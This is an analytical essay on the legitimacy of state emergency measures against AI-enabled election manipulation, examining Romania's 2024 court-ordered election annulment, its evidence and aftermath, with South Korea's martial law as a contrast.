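# When emergency state measures against AI-enabled political manipulation are legitimate

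## What is an emergency response to AI-enabled manipulation?

In the first week of December 2024, two democracies took drastic measures at least partly over the safety of elections. On 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Conspiracy theories about voter fraud were part of his motive, according to The Korea Times' *Election commission calls troops’ occupation of its headquarters ‘unconstitutional’* (2024). Troops occupied the offices of the National Election Commission and, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported, took five officials' phones. On 6 December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election two days before the runoff, on the ground that a covert social media campaign had distorted the first round. Does the difference between the two cases lie in whether the threat was real, what kind of body acted, what procedure it followed, or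 only in the fact that the Romanian decision stood and the Korean one did not?

AI-enabled manipulation means covert or deceptive political influence that relies on recommendation algorithms, automated accounts or AI-generated content. An emergency response is any measure outside the normal course of a campaign that a state takes to stop that influence or undo its result. "Emergency" is used loosely here, since few such measures rest on an emergency power in the strict sense, meaning legal authority to act faster or further than ordinary law allows because of an exceptional threat. The Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) declared no emergency and relied on its ordinary constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections. Yoon did use an emergency power in the strict sense, but that case did not depend on AI. It is included because it is a recent, well-documented example of a leader who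 cited threats to the state, including its elections, and then sent soldiers to the body that runs the elections.

### The measures, from mildest to most drastic

| Measure | Who usually decides | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Government, election commission or intelligence service | Officials can correct it, but voters may remember the accusation better than the correction |
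| Labelling of ads or AI content | Parliament or election commission makes the rule; campaigns and platforms apply it | Almost completely |
| Takedown of posts or accounts | The platform, sometimes on the order of a court or regulator | The post can return; the audience it would have had that week does not |
| Blocking a platform | Government, regulator or court | Access can return within hours, but every user loses it in the meantime |
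| Barring a candidate | Electoral authority, with appeal to a court | Reversible until the vote takes place, hardly at all afterwards |
| Banning a party | Usually a constitutional or supreme court | Rarely reversed; the party loses its organisation and often its seats |
| Annulling or postponing a vote | A top court or electoral body annuls; parliament, government or the electoral authority postpones | A new vote is possible, the old one is gone |
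| Declaring an emergency | President or government, often with a parliamentary check | The declaration can end in hours; arrests and searches have already happened |

The order is approximate. Blocking a major platform over the last weekend of a campaign affects millions of people, while excluding a fringe candidate affects far fewer, so ranking the measures by total harm might reverse the two. Timing also matters. Labels, warnings and takedowns cannot help once a round of voting is over, so a state that notices manipulation late has fewer mild options left.

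Most governments that worry about AI in campaigns are using measures near the top of the table. In October 2026, for example, Pakistan's election commission proposed that parties clearly disclose AI-generated campaign material and that deepfakes of candidates and officials be banned (Geo News, *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters*, 2026). Such rules bind everyone equally and leave the choice with voters, whereas annulment takes back a choice they have already made.

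Countries differ on who can annul an election. The main European reference on the subject is the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. An earlier survey by the Commission found that 31 of 59 member states gave the review of election results to a constitutional court, the highest judicial body or a specialised electoral court. In Norway, parliament has been able since 2022 to order a new election by a two-thirds vote if something extraordinary, such as a cyber-attack or a disinformation campaign, has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting. That wording covers a false message that the polling stations have closed, but it does not seem to cover a campaign that changed people's minds, which is what the Romanian court thought it was dealing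 with.

A rerun also does not fully reverse an annulment. The Venice Commission points out that a rerun never truly repeats the first election, because circumstances have changed by then. Candidates drop out, money runs short, and voters know how the first vote went.

In the column on who decides, the decision tends to move from governments to courts as the measures get heavier, but in the last row it returns to the executive, the branch with most to gain from misusing it. To limit that risk, South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in "wartime, war-like situations or other comparable national emergency states", as quoted in International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2024). It also lets parliament end martial law, and the National Assembly did so. The decree lasted about six hours (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*), but troops still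 had time to enter the election commission.

### The kinds of influence

Paying influencers is a new form of an old technique. Someone with a large following takes money to praise a candidate, often without disclosing it. In Romania, one IT businessman spent around €1 million on TikTok promotion for Călin Georgescu, the candidate at the centre of the annulment, according to intelligence documents summarised by OSW (2024), a Warsaw research centre.

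Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the use of accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. The accounts may be run by one person with thirty phones, by a simple script that posts the same comment a thousand times, or by a language model that words each comment differently.

Algorithmic amplification happens when a platform's ranking system shows some content to far more people than it would otherwise reach. Roughly, the system predicts which posts a user will watch or share and puts those first. Early likes and comments raise the prediction, so a group of linked accounts can fake early interest and get a post shown to real users, whose interest raises the prediction further. Coordinated accounts and amplification are therefore usually part of the same operation. Such operations are hard to judge afterwards because the later audience is genuine and the amplification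 may have happened without anyone at the platform intending it.

Deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people or events and could pass as genuine. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) gives two examples from the 2024 US campaign: a fake endorsement by Taylor Swift that Donald Trump reposted, and fake pictures of Trump's arrest that Democrats published. Some deepfakes are not clearly deceptive. In 2026 Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a Brazilian presidential candidate, showed a party convention an AI-generated version of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, urging support for the senator's bid. Most of the audience presumably knew that the father was in prison at the time. Brazil's top electoral court set new standards for deepfakes in political advertising but voted 4–3 not to punish the senator, reasoning that the convention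 was a private event held before his candidacy became official (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*).

Persuasive chatbots are language models used to persuade voters in one-on-one conversations. Their forerunner is the targeted advertisement, which campaigns aim at people using profiles of their fears and habits. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used personal data to profile voters, made that method notorious. A chatbot can respond to a voter's objections, while an advertisement is fixed once it goes out.

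The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act offers a workable way to decide which of these count as AI. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and lists content and recommendations among those outputs. This includes deepfake generators, chatbots and ranking systems like those that large platforms run, but not paid influencers. Coordinated accounts may or may not be covered, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, such as a script that repeats one comment, but includes a language model that varies the comment. Some cases will remain borderline, and the European Commission declined to attempt a complete list in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

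The distinction matters because the phrase "AI interference" tends to be applied to related misconduct that doesn't depend on AI. The Romanian court did object to AI and to the misuse of platform algorithms. But *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) also lists campaign material without the markings that electoral law requires, and a candidate who declared a budget of zero. Those would be offences even if the campaign had used posters. A court that can prove hidden funding has a firm basis for its ruling before it considers algorithms.

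### The legal ideas

Legality means that the body had the power to act under a public rule that already existed. If a bare majority of Norway's parliament ordered a new election, it would act illegally however bad the interference had been, because the constitution requires two-thirds. The Romanian case is harder because the court acted on its own initiative (ex officio), under a broad clause about ensuring that the election procedure is observed. The Venice Commission reads international standards as neither requiring nor forbidding this, but it calls the power enormous and wants it to have a clear legal basis.

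To be proportionate, a measure must have a legitimate aim, actually serve that aim, go no further than needed, and do less harm than it prevents. If officials mishandle the ballots in ten polling stations, the state should rerun the vote only in those ten. The rule of last resort (*ultima ratio*) is a stricter form of the "no further than needed" requirement, allowing a drastic measure only where milder ones cannot do the job. Proportionality is harder to apply to online campaigns, because a video's viewers are not confined to particular polling districts. A court cannot annul the vote only among people who watched it, so a dispute about online manipulation quickly moves towards a choice between annulling the whole election and annulling none of it.

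The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be of a fact. Norwegian law requires a finding that irregularities more likely than not affected the result, whereas Estonian law requires only that they possibly did. The burden of proof is who has to supply the evidence. A losing candidate who alleges vote-buying, for example, must bring the witnesses. When a court opens the case itself, no candidate has to supply the evidence, and the Venice Commission holds that the court must set out its evidence and explain why it is convinced.

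Proving a violation is different from proving its effect, and most of the difficulty with AI-enabled manipulation is in getting from the first to the second. Suppose a candidate wins by 300 votes and officials counted 400 ballots twice. Arithmetic shows that this violation could have decided the result. Now suppose instead that the winner hid €1 million of spending on videos. Bank records may prove that violation just as firmly, but nobody can calculate from them how many votes the videos changed. European standards still apply an outcome test, under which an election can be annulled only if irregularities may have affected the result. The Venice Commission thinks that requiring proof of an actual effect would set the bar too high, and asks instead for genuine and objective doubts about the result.

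A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real purpose of a measure. President Yoon spoke of anti-state activities by the opposition, but analysts cited by International IDEA thought the real trouble was a parliament that would not pass his budgets. The threat he described was thin, but a pretext can also be based on true facts. A government might have excellent evidence of a foreign network of fake accounts and use it to close a newspaper it had wanted to close for years. Evidence that the manipulation happened therefore doesn't by itself show that the measure isn't a pretext, though public argument usually stops there. Even without a pretext, an official who honestly fears for the election can still exceed the law.

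### Three senses of "legitimate"

People who disagree about whether a measure was legitimate often mean different things by the word. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, Fallon (2005), an American constitutional lawyer, separates legal, sociological and moral legitimacy. *Considering Legitimacy* (Metzger 2020) sets out the later version of the scheme. Legal legitimacy depends on whether the legal system's own norms permit a decision. Sociological legitimacy depends on whether the public believes that the law or the institution deserves respect for reasons beyond fear of the consequences. Moral legitimacy concerns whether the public ought to believe this, and whether officials are justified in using force to back the decision.

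Legality, public acceptance and moral justification were separate questions in both December cases. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon by eight votes to none, holding that the declaration broke the constitution and the Martial Law Act. Yet Yoon's supporters had earlier stormed a courthouse when its judges extended his detention, so a clear legal answer did not bring acceptance. Romania's annulment took effect and so had legal force, but OSW noted that commentators disputed whether the court had applied the law correctly, because it had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier. Someone could think the ruling lawful and still think it wrong to discard millions of honest votes over a campaign that those voters did not run. Someone could also think that the law gave the court no such power but that it was right to act anyway.

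From here on, "legitimate" means mainly legally valid and morally justified. Public acceptance is a poor test on its own, because an emergency measure against a hated party may be very popular. It is also hard to say whose acceptance would count. Metzger faults Fallon for passing over multiple and diverse publics, and an annulled election divides the public sharply, with the blocked candidate's voters on one side. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a rerun settles an election only if the losers believe its result. A court or commission choosing between two lawful measures therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose grounds voters can check for themselves.

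## What did Romania's Constitutional Court decide in December 2024, and on what evidence?

Romania's presidential election goes to a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority in the first round. In the first round, on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu came first with 22.94% of the vote. He ran without a party and had hardly appeared in the mainstream media. Elena Lasconi, of the centre-right Save Romania Union, and Marcel Ciolacu, the Social Democratic prime minister, took about 19% each, and George Simion, of the far-right AUR party, took just under 14%. Only 2,740 votes separated Lasconi from Ciolacu, according to G4Media's *Romania's Constitutional Court calls for recount in presidential election* (2024), so a small counting error could have changed who faced Georgescu in the runoff.

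### From recount to annulment

Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round. The judges rejected Sebastian Popescu's request as late. Cristian Terheș alleged fraud in the votes for Lasconi, and on 28 November the judges unanimously ordered a recount of every ballot, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes* (2024). The electoral bureau's recount left out the votes from abroad. The judges accepted it because nobody had contested those votes, according to Romania Insider's *Romania presidential elections 2024* (2024), and on 2 December they unanimously confirmed the result. They applied Article 52 of the presidential election law, which lets the Court annul an election when fraud has affected who wins or who reaches the runoff. The recount found no evidence of such fraud, according to ODIHR (2025),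 the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

Also on 28 November, President Klaus Iohannis convened the Supreme Council of National Defence. In a statement carried in Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*, the council announced that cyberattacks had aimed to influence the election, and that TikTok had given one candidate "massive exposure" by failing to label him as a political candidate. The council did not name him, but it clearly meant Georgescu. The judges did not ask for the underlying documents before ruling on 2 December, as the constitutional lawyer Bianca Selejan-Gutan notes in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024).

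Iohannis declassified the papers on 4 December. New complaints reached the Court the next day, and that evening it announced that it would examine them only after the runoff, because the deadline for the first round had passed. On 6 December the judges opened a file of their own and annulled the whole election the same day. They did not rely on the late complaints, although OSW describes the ruling as a response to them. By then some 37,000 Romanians abroad had already voted in the runoff, according to OSW.

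### Ruling 32/2024

All nine judges of Romania's Constitutional Court joined *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), or Ruling 32/2024. They first addressed their power to act under Article 146(f) of the constitution, which makes the Court responsible for ensuring that the procedure for electing the president is respected and for confirming the results. They rejected a narrow reading of that clause, reasoning that the Court guarantees the constitution's supremacy and must protect it throughout the election. They also cited matching provisions in the Court's own statute and in Article 3 of the election law.

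The judges did not mention Article 52, which they had applied four days earlier. Article 52 would have required a complaint within the deadline and fraud that affected who reached the runoff, but they read Article 146(f) as requiring neither. They had some precedent. Ragone (2026), in *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round*, points to a 2019 decision in which the Court claimed the power to verify every operation in a presidential election "in the last instance" and described an implied power for cases in which the interested parties have no other remedy. That supports a wide power of supervision, but it seems to assume that somebody has asked for a remedy. Ragone notes that lawyers had until then understood the Court to need a complaint.

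The judges then said that the state must prevent unjustified interference in elections and help voters cope with disinformation. They cited a declaration on digital technology and AI that the Venice Commission adopted on the day of the ruling.

The court's findings concerned the freedom of the vote, equality between candidates, and money. On the freedom of the vote, the judges held that an aggressive campaign for one candidate had misinformed voters by getting round electoral law and abusing social media algorithms. They found that material promoting him lacked legally required markings and that the platforms had given him preferential treatment. In their account, the campaign concealed that the videos were election advertising. They did not identify any false statement that voters had believed.

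On equality, the judges reasoned that one candidate's heavy exposure had reduced the others' online exposure in direct proportion, but they gave no measurements. The claim is not obviously true, since a viral candidate may draw in people who would otherwise have watched no politics.

The Court compared Georgescu's declared campaign budget of zero lei with the payments described in the intelligence documents, and added that everybody knows campaigns cost money. It found a breach of the rule that campaign finance must be transparent, but did not discuss whether Georgescu knew about his supporters' spending.

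The judges referred to Georgescu only as "one of the candidates". They did not attribute the campaign to Russia or any other state, mention the cyberattacks, or estimate how many votes the irregularities had changed.

The Court's order covered the entire electoral process, including the runoff votes already cast abroad. The government had to set a new date, and candidates had to register again, a requirement that later allowed the authorities to keep Georgescu out of the rerun. The judges also kept Iohannis in office past 21 December, when his term was due to end, relying on Article 83(2), which says that a president serves until a successor takes the oath. Selejan-Gutan thinks the clause is meant for ordinary handovers, and points out that the constitution lets parliament extend a term only in war or catastrophe. She still prefers the Court's solution to an interim president, because the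 constitution does not treat a failed election as a vacancy. However, the solution meant that a ruling based on papers Iohannis had declassified extended his own time in office.

### What the intelligence papers documented

The judges worked from five short papers by four agencies. The domestic intelligence service (SRI) wrote two. The Interior Ministry, the foreign intelligence service (SIE) and the Special Telecommunications Service (STS), which runs the systems that record turnout and add up the results, wrote one each. The papers mix observations, information from TikTok and inferences about who was responsible, sometimes in one sentence.

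The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI)'s *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) contains the most famous figure, a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign that became very active two weeks before the vote. The SRI did not explain how it had identified the network. It added that 797 of the accounts dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. TikTok was not available outside China in 2016, and on 5 December the SRI had to explain that people elsewhere could have opened accounts through VPNs (Lupășteanu, *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network*, 2024). Investigators often spot bots by their shared IP addresses, but these accounts did not share any. The SRI took this as a deliberate method, though one would also expect it from thousands of separate people.

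TikTok's figures, which the SRI included in the same note, are much smaller. The company found 1,183 accounts that used a campaign hashtag. Seventy-six existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the rest belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. TikTok also found 83 accounts that posted his name with set strings of emoji to exploit the ranking system. These accounts left 2,912 comments, and the SRI attributed 23% of them to Georgescu's official account, one of the few figures that link the candidate himself to this activity.

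Supporters coordinated on Telegram, where organisers gave them videos, hashtags and tips for getting past TikTok's checks, such as re-recording a clip so that it looked original. The main channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most joined after the vote. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), by an outside research group, confirmed the coordination but described it as "not inherently illegal". It was more critical of influencers who did not disclose that they had been paid.

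The evidence on influencers comes mainly from the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*. More than 100 influencers, with some 8 million active followers in total, described an ideal president under the hashtag "balance and verticality". A company that may have been fake paid them about 400 lei per 20,000 followers through an online marketplace. The videos did not name a candidate, but other accounts, some of them apparently fake, then wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. The ministry found that most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting, and that about half had dropped the content by the time it reported.

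The ministry also wrote that it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November. Those views came too late to affect the first-round vote. Yet the judges did not mention this passage when they found that abuse of algorithms had distorted that vote.

According to the SRI, the businessman behind the €1 million of TikTok promotion was Bogdan Peșchir, who used the account "bogpr". TikTok confirmed $381,000 of this, paid between 24 October and 24 November to users who were promoting Georgescu. Some of it was paid after campaigning had legally ended. A South African agency also offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. The confirmed payments alone contradict the idea that the campaign cost nothing. The SRI offered no evidence that Georgescu had asked for the money or that it came from abroad.

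The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks, launched from computers in over 33 countries. Attackers had compromised a map server belonging to the Permanent Electoral Authority, and login details for election websites had appeared on criminal forums of Russian origin. The officials concluded from the scale and methods that a state was probably behind the attacks, but admitted they had no clear data on the attacker or on any effect on the election. The STS had announced in its *Comunicat de presă* (2024) that no attack had altered any data and that the electronic totals matched the paper records. The two agencies seemed to contradict each other, as Romanian media reported, but both may have been right, since the compromised server was not part of the systems the STS runs.

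The evidence for a foreign state's role in the online campaign was weaker still. In its second note, the SRI wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts. But the same list included TikTok's findings that the campaign used no bot farms, that a very good marketing company was behind it and that the participants were basically "coordinated volunteers". The Interior Ministry inferred a Russian connection because Russia had run a campaign in Ukraine with small influencers, similar instructions and similar pay. Similar methods are a reason to investigate, but they are poor proof of who paid, because marketing firms use small influencers too. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) described Russian methods in general and called Romania a target, but did not mention Georgescu. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook*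 (Šlerka, 2025) found that by May 2025 nobody had proved the Russian influence that the SRI alluded to.

The SRI stated as fact that the campaign had secured Georgescu's first place, and supported this with polls that put him at less than 1% in early November, 6.2% in mid-month and 10.6% on 20–21 November. The rise fits the timing of the campaign. But the final poll was less than half his actual share, so either the polls were badly wrong or a great many voters moved to him in three days. The SRI did not try to separate the campaign's effect from other reasons for voting for an outsider.

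### How much of this was AI?

The papers contain almost no evidence of AI use beyond TikTok's recommendation system. People made the videos and took the payments, and supporters followed instructions on Telegram. Some of the commenting accounts may have been fake, but neither the SRI nor the Interior Ministry claimed that software wrote the comments. Only the SIE mentioned AI. It listed deepfakes, rapid content production and personalised propaganda among the things Russia does or wants to do, but did not connect any of them to this election.

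The judges nevertheless wrote that, according to the papers, the campaign had involved a non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". That is accurate if AI includes recommendation algorithms, as it does under the EU's definition, and the case then counts as AI-enabled manipulation in the broad sense. The papers do not support a claim that the campaign used generated content or persuasive chatbots. The judges named no AI tool, so it is unclear which kind of AI they meant.

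### Objections and replies

The judges found unlabelled advertising and undeclared money, but made no finding about Russia. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile close reading, found no actual evidence of Russian interference in the papers. That is largely right, but it is a limited objection to a ruling that did not find such interference. Some of the ruling's supporters also misread it. International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025* gives its basis as "substantial evidence of foreign interference". The evidence on advertising and money was better, since electoral officials had checked Georgescu's posts for the required code and found none, and TikTok had confirmed the payments. Still, the judges took all of it from agency summaries and did not explain why they found those convincing.

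The judges decided on the written file within one day, without hearing Georgescu or giving him a chance to dispute the figures or explain the zero budget. Roghină (2025), in *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election*, sees the ruling as a militant defence of democracy but criticises its brief reasoning and lack of procedural safeguards. Marian Enache, who presided over the ruling, stresses in Lawyers Week's *Marian Enache, President of the Constitutional Court of Romania* that the constitution makes the Court the only electoral judge for presidential elections. This explains why the Court could act, but not why it could not ask Georgescu for a written reply. The runoff was only two days away, which was a real constraint, but even one day would have allowed some response.

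The reversal within four days is harder to judge. The two rulings dealt with different questions, since a recount can reveal false totals but not who paid for videos. Simina Tănăsescu, a judge on the Court and by 2026 its president, defended the timing in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). She argued that the Court could not have established the violation of voting rights earlier, and that it examines some campaign issues only at the end, when it validates the election as a whole. This defence is fair for the payments, because the public did not learn what TikTok had confirmed until 4 December. It is weak for the missing labels, because the electoral bureau had ordered TikTok to remove unmarked Georgescu material on 20 November, before anyone voted, and the defence council had complained publicly about the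 labelling four days before the Court confirmed the result.

The judges did not need the missing estimate of effect, because they treated the violation of voters' and candidates' rights as sufficient in itself. They named restoring trust and removing suspicion as the aims of their review. Ragone describes a similar, intermediate approach, in which severe irregularities can justify annulment without conclusive proof that they changed the result. But suspicion is easy to produce. If suspicion is enough, the governments that hold the intelligence files can create grounds for annulment by choosing what to declassify and when.

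Many Romanians also suspected a partisan motive. Ciolacu had narrowly missed the runoff, and a rerun gave his party another chance. He called the annulment the only correct solution. *Top court annuls Romania's first round of presidential voting* (McGrath, 2024) reports that Lasconi, who lost the runoff place she had won, called it "illegal, immoral" and argued that the vote should go ahead and the state should deal with the interference afterwards. Tănăsescu denies ever feeling direct political pressure. The unanimous vote is weak evidence against a party plot, since judges can agree for different reasons. Lasconi's proposal also had a serious drawback, because if Georgescu had won, the Court would have faced the same evidence with a president-elect in place.

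Bercea (2025) says that Romanian lawyers are divided over the Court's 2024 election rulings and that part of society regards the rulings as illegitimate. Verfassungsblog's *On Means and Ends* (2024) accepts that keeping out a far-right, pro-Russian candidate might suit pro-European parties, but argues that the Court did so through decisions that conflicted with the constitutional order. Ragone thinks officials should have dealt with the campaign before the vote, and blames the debatable evidence and poor reasoning for much of the damage to the Court's standing.

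### The case in Strasbourg

The ruling was final in Romania, so on 16 December 2024 Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights. A committee of three judges unanimously declared his application inadmissible in a decision dated 11 February 2025 and notified on 6 March. The reasons given in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) have little to do with TikTok.

His main complaint relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees free elections in "the choice of the legislature". A presidential election can fall under it only if the president has real lawmaking power, such as the power to initiate and adopt laws or wide powers to control their passage. The Strasbourg judges noted that they had never found a president who met this test. Romania's president falls far short of it, because the constitution makes parliament the sole legislative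 authority, and the president can send a law back once but must sign it if parliament passes it again. The complaint therefore fell outside the Convention.

The complaint about the missing hearing failed for a similar reason. The right to a fair trial in Article 6 covers civil rights and criminal charges, but the judges classed standing for president as a political right, and the ruling had not convicted Georgescu of anything. Without an arguable claim under Article 6, he also had no right to a remedy under Article 13. He had also invoked freedom of expression and association, but his lawyer supplied no arguments, and the judges rejected those complaints as manifestly ill-founded.

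No international court has therefore examined the evidence, the procedure or the proportionality of the annulment. If the Romanian judges had annulled a parliamentary election on the same ten pages, the European Court of Human Rights could have examined the decision under Article 3 of Protocol No. 1. In any Convention state whose president has as little legislative power as Romania's, a candidate in an annulled presidential election cannot use that article either, so the safeguards have to come from national law.

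## What has come to light about the Romanian election since?

No international court examined the evidence, so any confirmation of the Constitutional Court's findings had to come from elsewhere. Journalists and tax officials traced the money, prosecutors built a criminal case against Georgescu, TikTok published figures on fake accounts, and the European Commission investigated TikTok. None of them set out to check whether the annulment was justified. Nicușor Dan, who beat AUR's George Simion in the rerun in May 2025, promised a report on that question but had not published it by early December 2026.

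### Who paid

The most awkward finding came two weeks after the ruling, when the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a governing party with its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă. The influencers had described an ideal president under the hashtag "balance and verticality". The PNL denied having paid to promote Georgescu. Both the report and the denial could be true, because the Interior Ministry had found that other accounts added Georgescu's name in the comments. The PNL may have bought videos that somebody else then used to promote him.

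If Snoop was right that the client was a Romanian party, the ministry's inference of a Russian connection from similar methods in Ukraine is much weaker. It would also mean that a rival party paid for some of the unlabelled advertising that the judges treated as part of one candidate's campaign. That doesn't clear Georgescu's supporters, because hidden advertising misleads voters whoever pays for it, and Bogdan Peșchir's payments to TikTok users were separate. *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections*, by OCCRP, an international network of investigative reporters, puts the undeclared endorsements at more than €1 million, but this is the Romanian investigators' figure, not OCCRP's own count.

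### The criminal cases

In September 2025 prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial with Horațiu Potra, the alleged leader of a paramilitary group, and 20 other people. Prosecutor General Alex Florența called Georgescu "the beneficiary of Russia's hybrid war actions", which he said included cyberattacks, disinformation and aggressive promotion on social media, according to Marica's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. But a candidate can benefit from an operation without knowing about it, and the main charge concerns something else.

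Bursa's *CAB* lists the charges against Georgescu as complicity in attempted actions against the constitutional order and repeated communication of false information. Some co-defendants also face weapons and explosives charges. Prosecutors allege that Georgescu and Potra met on 7 December 2024, the day after the annulment. A conviction on the main charge would therefore tell us how Georgescu reacted to the annulment, but very little about how he won the first round.

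On 9 March 2026 a Bucharest judge excluded from the evidence 17 statements that members of Potra's group had given as witnesses before they became defendants, because the questioning had violated their right to silence, according to Romania Insider's *Bucharest Court invalidates witness testimonies in coup attempt case*. The Bucharest Court of Appeal nevertheless found the indictment lawful in a decision communicated on 2 April, according to Dumitrescu's *Court rules to continue coup d’état trial*. The defence announced an appeal. On 6 August the High Court of Cassation and Justice let the trial go ahead, without ruling on whether the charges are true, according to *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (2026).

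Romania Insider's *Romania’s former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu released from judicial supervision* reports that Georgescu faces a second case over fascist and racist propaganda between 2020 and 2025, including praise for Romania's wartime dictator Ion Antonescu. Those allegations are relevant to whether Georgescu was a danger to democracy, but not to whether anyone distorted the vote.

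Prosecutors are also investigating the annulment itself. In October 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office confirmed that it had opened a criminal file in July, after some 600 complaints (Marin 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). The file is *in rem*, meaning that it concerns an event and names no suspect. Neither the file nor the number of complaints is evidence that the judges or anyone else committed a crime, because opening a file *in rem* is the normal first step in Romania and the complaints reflect public anger.

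### TikTok and the European Commission

TikTok supplied the most important new evidence of manipulation. In 2025 it disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had worked through a seller of fake engagement and posted large numbers of comments to promote Georgescu and AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). That total is closer to the SRI's much-doubted figure of 25,000 than to the 1,183 accounts TikTok had reported before the ruling.

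This evidence supports the judges only in part. TikTok dated the network to December 2024, which could be when the accounts were active or when the company removed them. If they were active only in December, they came too late to affect the vote on 24 November. They also promoted AUR, whose leader had run against Georgescu in that round, so the buyer was not simply trying to help one candidate. The use of a commercial seller also does not reveal who the buyer was or which country the buyer was in.

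The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. It suspects that TikTok failed to do so for the Romanian vote, according to The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). The investigation covers TikTok's recommendation system and its policies on political advertising and paid political content. TikTok answered that it does not accept paid political ads and proactively removes misinformation, according to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*. This answer misses part of the problem, because the money in Romania went to influencers and not to TikTok for advertising.

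When the European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "serious indications that foreign actors interfered". The Commission had acted on information from the Romanian authorities, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Its decision to investigate therefore did not independently confirm what the Romanian agencies had written.

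In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts, and Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, two Romanian members of the European Parliament, called its reaction "unacceptably slow". In October, nearly 22 months after opening the case, it was still asking TikTok for evidence. It can fine the company up to 6% of its turnover. The case has led TikTok to change how it detects and labels political accounts. In a separate matter, EU regulators did accuse TikTok, on 6 November 2026, of breaking EU rules through its "rabbit hole" effect, Sîrbu (2026) reported in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*.

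*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) described two speeds of enforcement under the Act, a slow analysis of systemic risks and a fast, politically charged reaction to crises. The Romanian judges had two days before the runoff, and the Commission has taken far longer than anyone could postpone an election. Even a finding against TikTok would concern only how the company managed risk and would not establish how many votes the campaign had moved.

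### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dan talked mainly about Russia in 2025 and most of 2026. In 2025 he gave EU leaders a report on alleged Russian manipulation in Georgescu's favour, and AUR responded with a 47-page document dismissing the claims, according to *Romanian nationalists claim they have 'proof of a coup' over canceled elections*. Moscow denies interfering. In August 2026, Popescu and Vochin (2026) reported in *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan* that, according to an official reply, his longer report would cover two decades of Russian hybrid action against Romania and Europe. A report that broad could show a pattern of Russian behaviour without showing that Russia ran this campaign. The foreign intelligence paper of December 2024 also described a pattern without showing that Russia was responsible for the campaign.

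AUR published its own 432-page report on 23 November and insisted that Dan's report "does not exist", according to *AUR prezintă un raport cu „trei lucruri extrem de grave”* (Ionescu, 2026). Judging by the extracts in *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor* (Cristescu, 2026), the party mainly argued about who had a motive to annul the election. It said the Social Democrats and the PNL, who governed together, had lost any chance of the presidency in the first round, in a year when each spent tens of millions of lei of public subsidies on press and propaganda. It also said the EU did not want an awkward partner with a veto. AUR blamed the Biden administration and the opposition party USR too, and described the accusation of Russian interference as a "common language" among all of them.

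The governing parties did have a motive, and the PNL's reported payments make it harder to see it as a bystander. But motive is weak evidence of what nine judges thought, and not everyone on AUR's list had that motive. USR's candidate, Elena Lasconi, lost her place in the runoff because of the annulment. AUR has interests of its own, as its leader lost the rerun and fake TikTok accounts had promoted the party.

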